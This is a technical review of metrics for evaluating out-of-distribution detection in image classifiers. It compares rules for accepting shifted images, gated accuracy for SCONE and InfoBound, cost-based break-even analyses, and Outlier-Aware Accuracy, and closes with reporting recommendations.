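*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* argues for rejecting shifted images that fall outside a model's reliable operating conditions. Its main example is a classifier that labels skin lesions as malignant or benign. The training photographs contained no ink, rulers or colour charts. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink marks and by 9 on photographs with black ink marks.

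An artefact can hide or distort the evidence needed for a diagnosis. The paper argues that the system should then reject the image even if the predicted label is correct, because a prediction that is right by luck is unreliable.

Lucky guesses inflate accuracy most when there are few classes. Suppose a two-class network can classify 60 of 100 marked photographs and guesses on the other 40. If half the guesses are right, its accuracy is 80%, but a doctor has no reason to trust 20 of those 80 correct answers, and accuracy alone doesn't show which 20 they are.

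Under this position, it is hard to decide which images to reject. The paper describes a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no universal boundary between them. Its experiments count every photograph with ink as one that should be rejected. A classifier that loses 9 points of accuracy may still label most of those photographs correctly, so this rule also discards useful answers.

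Current detectors don't reliably find the harmful artefacts either. Among artefacts that are hard to detect, most methods do better when the artefact's colour resembles the part of the image the classifier relies on. With a ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 76.98% for red ink, which resembles a lesion, but only 63.64% for green, purple and black ink. Across the real ink and colour-chart tests, detectors that use hidden features scored an average of 7.1 points lower when the colour was dissimilar, compared with 1.5 points lower for detectors that use the network's outputs or last features.

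A likely reason is that colour changes tend to shift an image's features in directions along which ordinary images already vary widely. The Mahalanobis score gives less weight to these directions, so it can underestimate a large change in colour. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors.

Training with strong random colour changes raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC for the dissimilar inks to 75.16%, but it lowered MSP's AUROC for red ink by 11 points and the classifier's ID accuracy by 5.5 points.

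The paper also tests whether its effect is just another form of the trade-off between generalisation and detection. Across ink colours, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 0.39, but the comparison covers only four colours, and the red and green groups have just 22 photographs each, so it neither establishes nor rules out a relationship.

### Accepting what the classifier gets right

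Averly and Chao propose a rule that depends on the classifier. The detector should accept an image if the predicted label is correct and reject it otherwise:

target = accept if ŷ(x) = y, and reject if ŷ(x) ≠ y

The detector should therefore accept images that the classifier labels correctly, whether clean or shifted, and reject those it mislabels. It should reject every novel image, since any label would be wrong. This removes the need to decide how much snow should cause an image of a car to be rejected, because the detector should accept the image whenever the classifier labels the car correctly.

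Averly and Chao also change the threshold, setting it to accept 95% of correctly labelled ID images rather than 95% of all ID images. Suppose a classifier labels 760 of 1,000 clean images correctly. The usual threshold accepts 950 images, at least 190 of them mislabelled. The new threshold has to accept only 722 of the 760 correctly labelled images, and it can be stricter because mislabelled images usually score lower.

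In tests with a ResNet-50 and eight collections of novel images, every detector accepted a smaller share of the novel images under the stricter threshold. MSP improved the most and matched newer scores. It was also the best at separating correct from incorrect labels on clean images, and generally the best on shifted ones. No detector was consistently best at rejecting novel classes.

Averly and Chao also report good news about the trade-off: networks that were more accurate on shifted images were better at separating their correct answers from their mistakes. They measured this separation with the F1 score,

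F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of accepted shifted images with a correct label, and recall is the share of correctly labelled shifted images that the detector accepts. But F1 rises with accuracy even if the detector does nothing. A detector that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet-R, its F1 would be 53% with the ResNet-50 and 75% with CLIP. Some of the reported relationship is therefore arithmetic, and F1 alone can't show how much.

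The rule has two other weaknesses. It rewards the detector for accepting lucky guesses, the objection raised in the study of skin lesions. It also makes the set of images the detector should accept depend on the classifier, so retraining the classifier can change the detection score even if the OOD scores stay the same.

### Uncertainty, distance and unfamiliarity

Researchers use both scores computed from logits and distance scores to judge whether an image came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues make the more general criticism that neither measures this. Logit scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label fits, and distance scores measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images.

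The difference produces errors in both directions. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network should be uncertain about their labels. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with the novel images in ImageNet-OOD, logit-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident on striped patterns from the Textures collection as on known images, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 ImageNet networks, logit-based scores had an average FPR95 above 60%.

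Their text experiment shows how much the verdict on a detector depends on what it should reject. They used BART, a language model trained on the MultiNLI collection to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on MultiNLI, but FPR95 was above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI. Li and colleagues count both as failures. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so a detector should accept its sentence pairs if the rule is to accept known classes in new conditions. QNLI is a clearer failure because it pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

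To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and novel images. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear detector might separate images that a linear one cannot.

In the same experiments, keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding these directions required examples of the novel images, and directions that improved detection on one collection worsened it on others.

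Estimating how common an input is among the training data, p(x), does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement x. Known inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and novel inputs with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the known inputs ranks each input by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating lower values of x as more familiar gives 92.1%. A density model centred far to the left would produce this better ranking while describing the known data very badly. The best ranking depends on the ratio p(x|novel)/p(x), and the known data provide no information about the numerator.

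Adding an "unknown" class to the classifier supplies some of the missing information, but only about outliers like those in training. In one experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the unknown class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.

Li and colleagues advise developers to choose deliberately between generalising and detecting. For mild changes, such as noise or images from another hospital, they think many users would prefer a correct label to an alarm.

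Their criticism applies less to Averly and Chao's rule. Uncertainty about the label is relevant evidence of whether the label is wrong, even though it is poor evidence of where an image came from. This may be why MSP does well under that rule. MSP still fails when a network confidently labels a deer as a horse.

All these rules also assume that someone can say which classes are new. But Long and colleagues' heap-of-sand argument applies to classes as well as to appearance. If a classifier knows "car" and "truck", a pickup could be an unusual truck or a member of a new class. Anyone computing a joint score has to decide such cases before counting mistakes, and two reasonable people could decide them differently.

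### Counting only accepted answers

Zhu and colleagues object that Bai and colleagues tested SCONE's accuracy and its detection on separate sets of images. A deployed system cannot sort its inputs into those sets beforehand.

Their alternative is to apply the detector first and count a label only if the detector accepts the image. With τ set to accept 95% of ID validation images, the measures for shifted images are

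gated accuracy = average of 1{E(x) ≤ τ and ŷ(x) = y}

acceptance rate = average of 1{E(x) ≤ τ}

Both averages include all the shifted images, even rejected ones. Zhu and colleagues also compute gated accuracy on clean images. They call the measures SI-Acc and SI-Recall, where SI stands for "semantic in", meaning a known class.

The table compares SCONE with InfoBound, the paper's own method, on noisy CIFAR-10 images. The networks in each row were trained with a different collection of novel images in the unlabelled pool. All figures are percentages.

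| Novel classes | Method | Shifted accuracy | Gated accuracy | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SCONE | 84.69 | 58.99 | 62.13 |
| SVHN | InfoBound | 84.38 | 76.82 | 85.95 |
| Textures | SCONE | 85.56 | 63.56 | 67.30 |
| Textures | InfoBound | 85.07 | 69.55 | 74.07 |
| LSUN-C | SCONE | 84.58 | 61.40 | 64.92 |
| LSUN-C | InfoBound | 84.63 | 78.30 | 87.78 |

Ordinary shifted accuracy does not reflect a large difference between the methods. With SVHN house numbers as the novel class, SCONE and InfoBound label almost the same share of noisy images correctly, but SCONE's detector rejects many more of them.

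A higher acceptance rate is not always an improvement, because it also counts accepted images that the classifier mislabels. Gated accuracy does not penalise those mistakes either, because a wrong label contributes zero whether the detector accepts or rejects the image. If a developer loosened the threshold until the detector accepted everything, gated accuracy would rise to ordinary shifted accuracy. Only the fixed threshold prevents this, so gated accuracy needs to appear beside the share of novel images accepted at the same threshold.

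### Four outcomes for a noisy image

If the ordinary and gated figures describe the same networks, subtraction gives the share of images with each outcome. With SVHN as the novel class, SCONE accepts 62.13% of the noisy images. It both accepts and correctly labels 58.99% of all noisy images, so it accepts 3.14% with a wrong label. It correctly labels 84.69% in total, so its detector rejects 25.70% despite a correct label.

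| Outcome for noisy images | SCONE | InfoBound |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, accepted | 58.99% | 76.82% |
| Wrong label, accepted | 3.14% | 9.13% |
| Correct label, rejected | 25.70% | 7.56% |
| Wrong label, rejected | 12.17% | 6.49% |

SCONE is more cautious than InfoBound. About 5% of the labels it accepts are wrong, compared with nearly 11% for InfoBound, but it also rejects more than three times as many correct answers.

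Which system is better depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let rejecting a correct answer cost 1 and accepting a wrong one cost c. For every 100 noisy images, the expected costs are

SCONE: 3.14c + 25.70

InfoBound: 9.13c + 7.56

The two are equal when c = 18.14/5.99, or about 3.0. If accepting an error is more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, SCONE is preferable on noisy images. The same calculation gives 2.8 for LSUN-C and 8.3 for Textures.

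This assumes no penalty for rejecting a wrong label. If a person has to inspect every rejected image, each rejection carries the same penalty whether or not the label was right. The break-even ratio with SVHN then rises to about 4.0, because SCONE rejects 37.87% of the noisy images and InfoBound rejects 14.05%.

The published figures are inconsistent with the detection threshold, which should reject only about 5% of clean images. On these images, SCONE has an accuracy of 94.65% and a gated accuracy of 85.50%, so its detector must reject at least 9.15% of them. For InfoBound the minimum is 8.15%. Either the threshold was stricter on test images than on validation images, or the two sets of results come from different runs. The break-even ratios therefore illustrate the method but are not precise measurements.

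The calculation also compares the methods at a single threshold each, which may not be the best one for that method. A looser threshold would let SCONE keep more correct answers, but it would also let through more errors and more novel images. A fairer comparison would apply the same penalties to both methods and use the threshold that gives each its lowest total penalty.

### Adding the novel images

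A system receives novel images as well as noisy ones. With SVHN as the source of novel images, SCONE accepts 10.86% of them and InfoBound 2.92%, if the FPR95 values also apply at the threshold used for the gated figures. Accepting a novel image always produces a wrong label, so we can also assign it a penalty of c.

Let q be the share of novel images in a stream that otherwise contains only noisy images of known classes. SCONE is cheaper when

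(1 − q) × (5.99c − 18.14) > 7.94qc

The left side is SCONE's advantage on noisy images, and the right side is InfoBound's advantage on novel ones.

| Novel images in the stream | SCONE is cheaper if c is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 7.0 |
| 40% | 26 |
| 43% or more | Never |

Suppose an accepted error carries five times the penalty of a rejected correct answer. In a stream of 1,000 images with 100 novel ones, the total penalty is about 427 for SCONE and 493 for InfoBound. With 300 novel images, it is about 453 for SCONE and 416 for InfoBound. The ranking reverses even though the networks and thresholds stay the same.

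A real stream would also contain clean images. For a system that rarely meets unusual conditions, such as a car usually driven in sunshine, even a small difference in how many clean images the two methods reject could matter more than a large difference in their performance under noise.

### Outlier-Aware Accuracy

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, combine the outcomes into one figure, which they call Outlier-Aware Accuracy (OAA). At a given threshold,

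OAA = (accepted images with a correct label + rejected OOD images with a wrong predicted label) / all test images

Here, "OOD" covers both covariate-shifted and novel images. The system succeeds on a noisy image of a truck if it accepts the image with the label "truck" or rejects it after predicting "cat". This rule is close to Averly and Chao's, but it gives no credit for rejecting a clean image that the system mislabels.

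On the noisy images in the SVHN example, OAA would be 58.99 + 12.17 = 71.16% for SCONE and 76.82 + 6.49 = 83.31% for InfoBound. The second number in each sum is the percentage of images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector rejected, which gated accuracy does not count as successes. OAA also includes novel images, which gated accuracy leaves out.

But OAA treats an accepted error and a rejected correct answer as equally bad, which amounts to setting c to 1. InfoBound therefore has the higher OAA in this example, whatever the share of novel images. A hospital that considered a wrong diagnosis ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral could reasonably prefer the system with the lower OAA.

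To avoid choosing a threshold, Wang and colleagues average OAA over N thresholds:

mOAA = (1/N) × Σᵢ OAA at threshold i

The table gives mOAA from their large-scale experiments. ARPL is a training method that learns points in feature space far from all the known classes. The outlier exposure network used YFCC15M, a large set of web images, as auxiliary outliers during training.

| Score | Ordinary training | ARPL | Outlier exposure |
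|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.623 |
| Largest logit | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.611 |
| Energy | 0.655 | 0.657 | 0.611 |
| Largest logit with ReAct | 0.655 | 0.659 | 0.583 |
| Energy with ReAct | 0.641 | 0.646 | 0.597 |

MSP has the highest mOAA with every kind of training, though its lead over the largest logit is tiny for the first two. The order changes when the goal is only to detect that conditions have changed. With ordinary training, energy separated the renditions in ImageNet-R from clean images with an AUROC of 87.04%, against 80.53% for MSP, and corrupted images from clean ones with 68.05%, against 64.63%. Energy is therefore better for a detector that should flag all shifted images, while MSP is at least as good for one that should accept the shifted images that the classifier labels correctly.

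Outlier exposure did worst with every score. With the largest logit as the score, its average AUROC on new classes was 71.12%, compared with 84.05% for ordinary training, so its poor result doesn't reflect better detection at the expense of accuracy. Using scene photographs from Places as the outliers gave 80.81%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, outlier exposure had raised MSP's average AUROC from 93.41% to 98.57%. Wang and colleagues found that detection was better when the auxiliary outliers resembled the novel test images, and such outliers were much harder to find for ImageNet.

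The averaging in mOAA makes its values hard to interpret. At the strictest threshold the system rejects every image, including those it would classify correctly, and at the loosest it accepts every novel image. No real system would use either threshold, but both lower the average. No useful classifier can therefore reach an mOAA of 1 if the thresholds cover the full range, even if one threshold separates the images perfectly. mOAA also depends on how the thresholds are spaced and on the mix of test images. A curve of OAA against the threshold, which Wang and colleagues also plot, is more useful to someone who has to choose a threshold.

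### What to report

A joint test should use one trained network and one threshold for both tasks, with the threshold fixed before anyone looks at the novel test images. For each kind of known input, the results should include the four outcomes in the SCONE and InfoBound comparison, which include the acceptance rate. For each collection of novel images, the results need only include the share that the detector accepts at that threshold.

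These figures let readers apply their own costs. For a kind of input g with frequency π_g,

expected cost = sum over g of π_g × (c × wrong labels accepted + correct labels rejected)

where the last two quantities are shares of that kind of input. If inspecting a rejected image is expensive, "correct labels rejected" becomes "all images rejected". The report should state the values it assumes for c and π_g, and preferably show how far they could change before another method became cheaper.

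Different shifts need separate rows, because an average can hide the one that matters. Purple ink reduced the skin classifier's accuracy more than twice as much as black ink did, and a corrupted photograph poses a different problem from a painting. Where an artefact could make the task impossible, someone who knows the task should also mark which images still contain enough evidence for a label. For skin photographs, a dermatologist should judge whether the lesion is still readable under the ink before anyone counts a rejection as a mistake.
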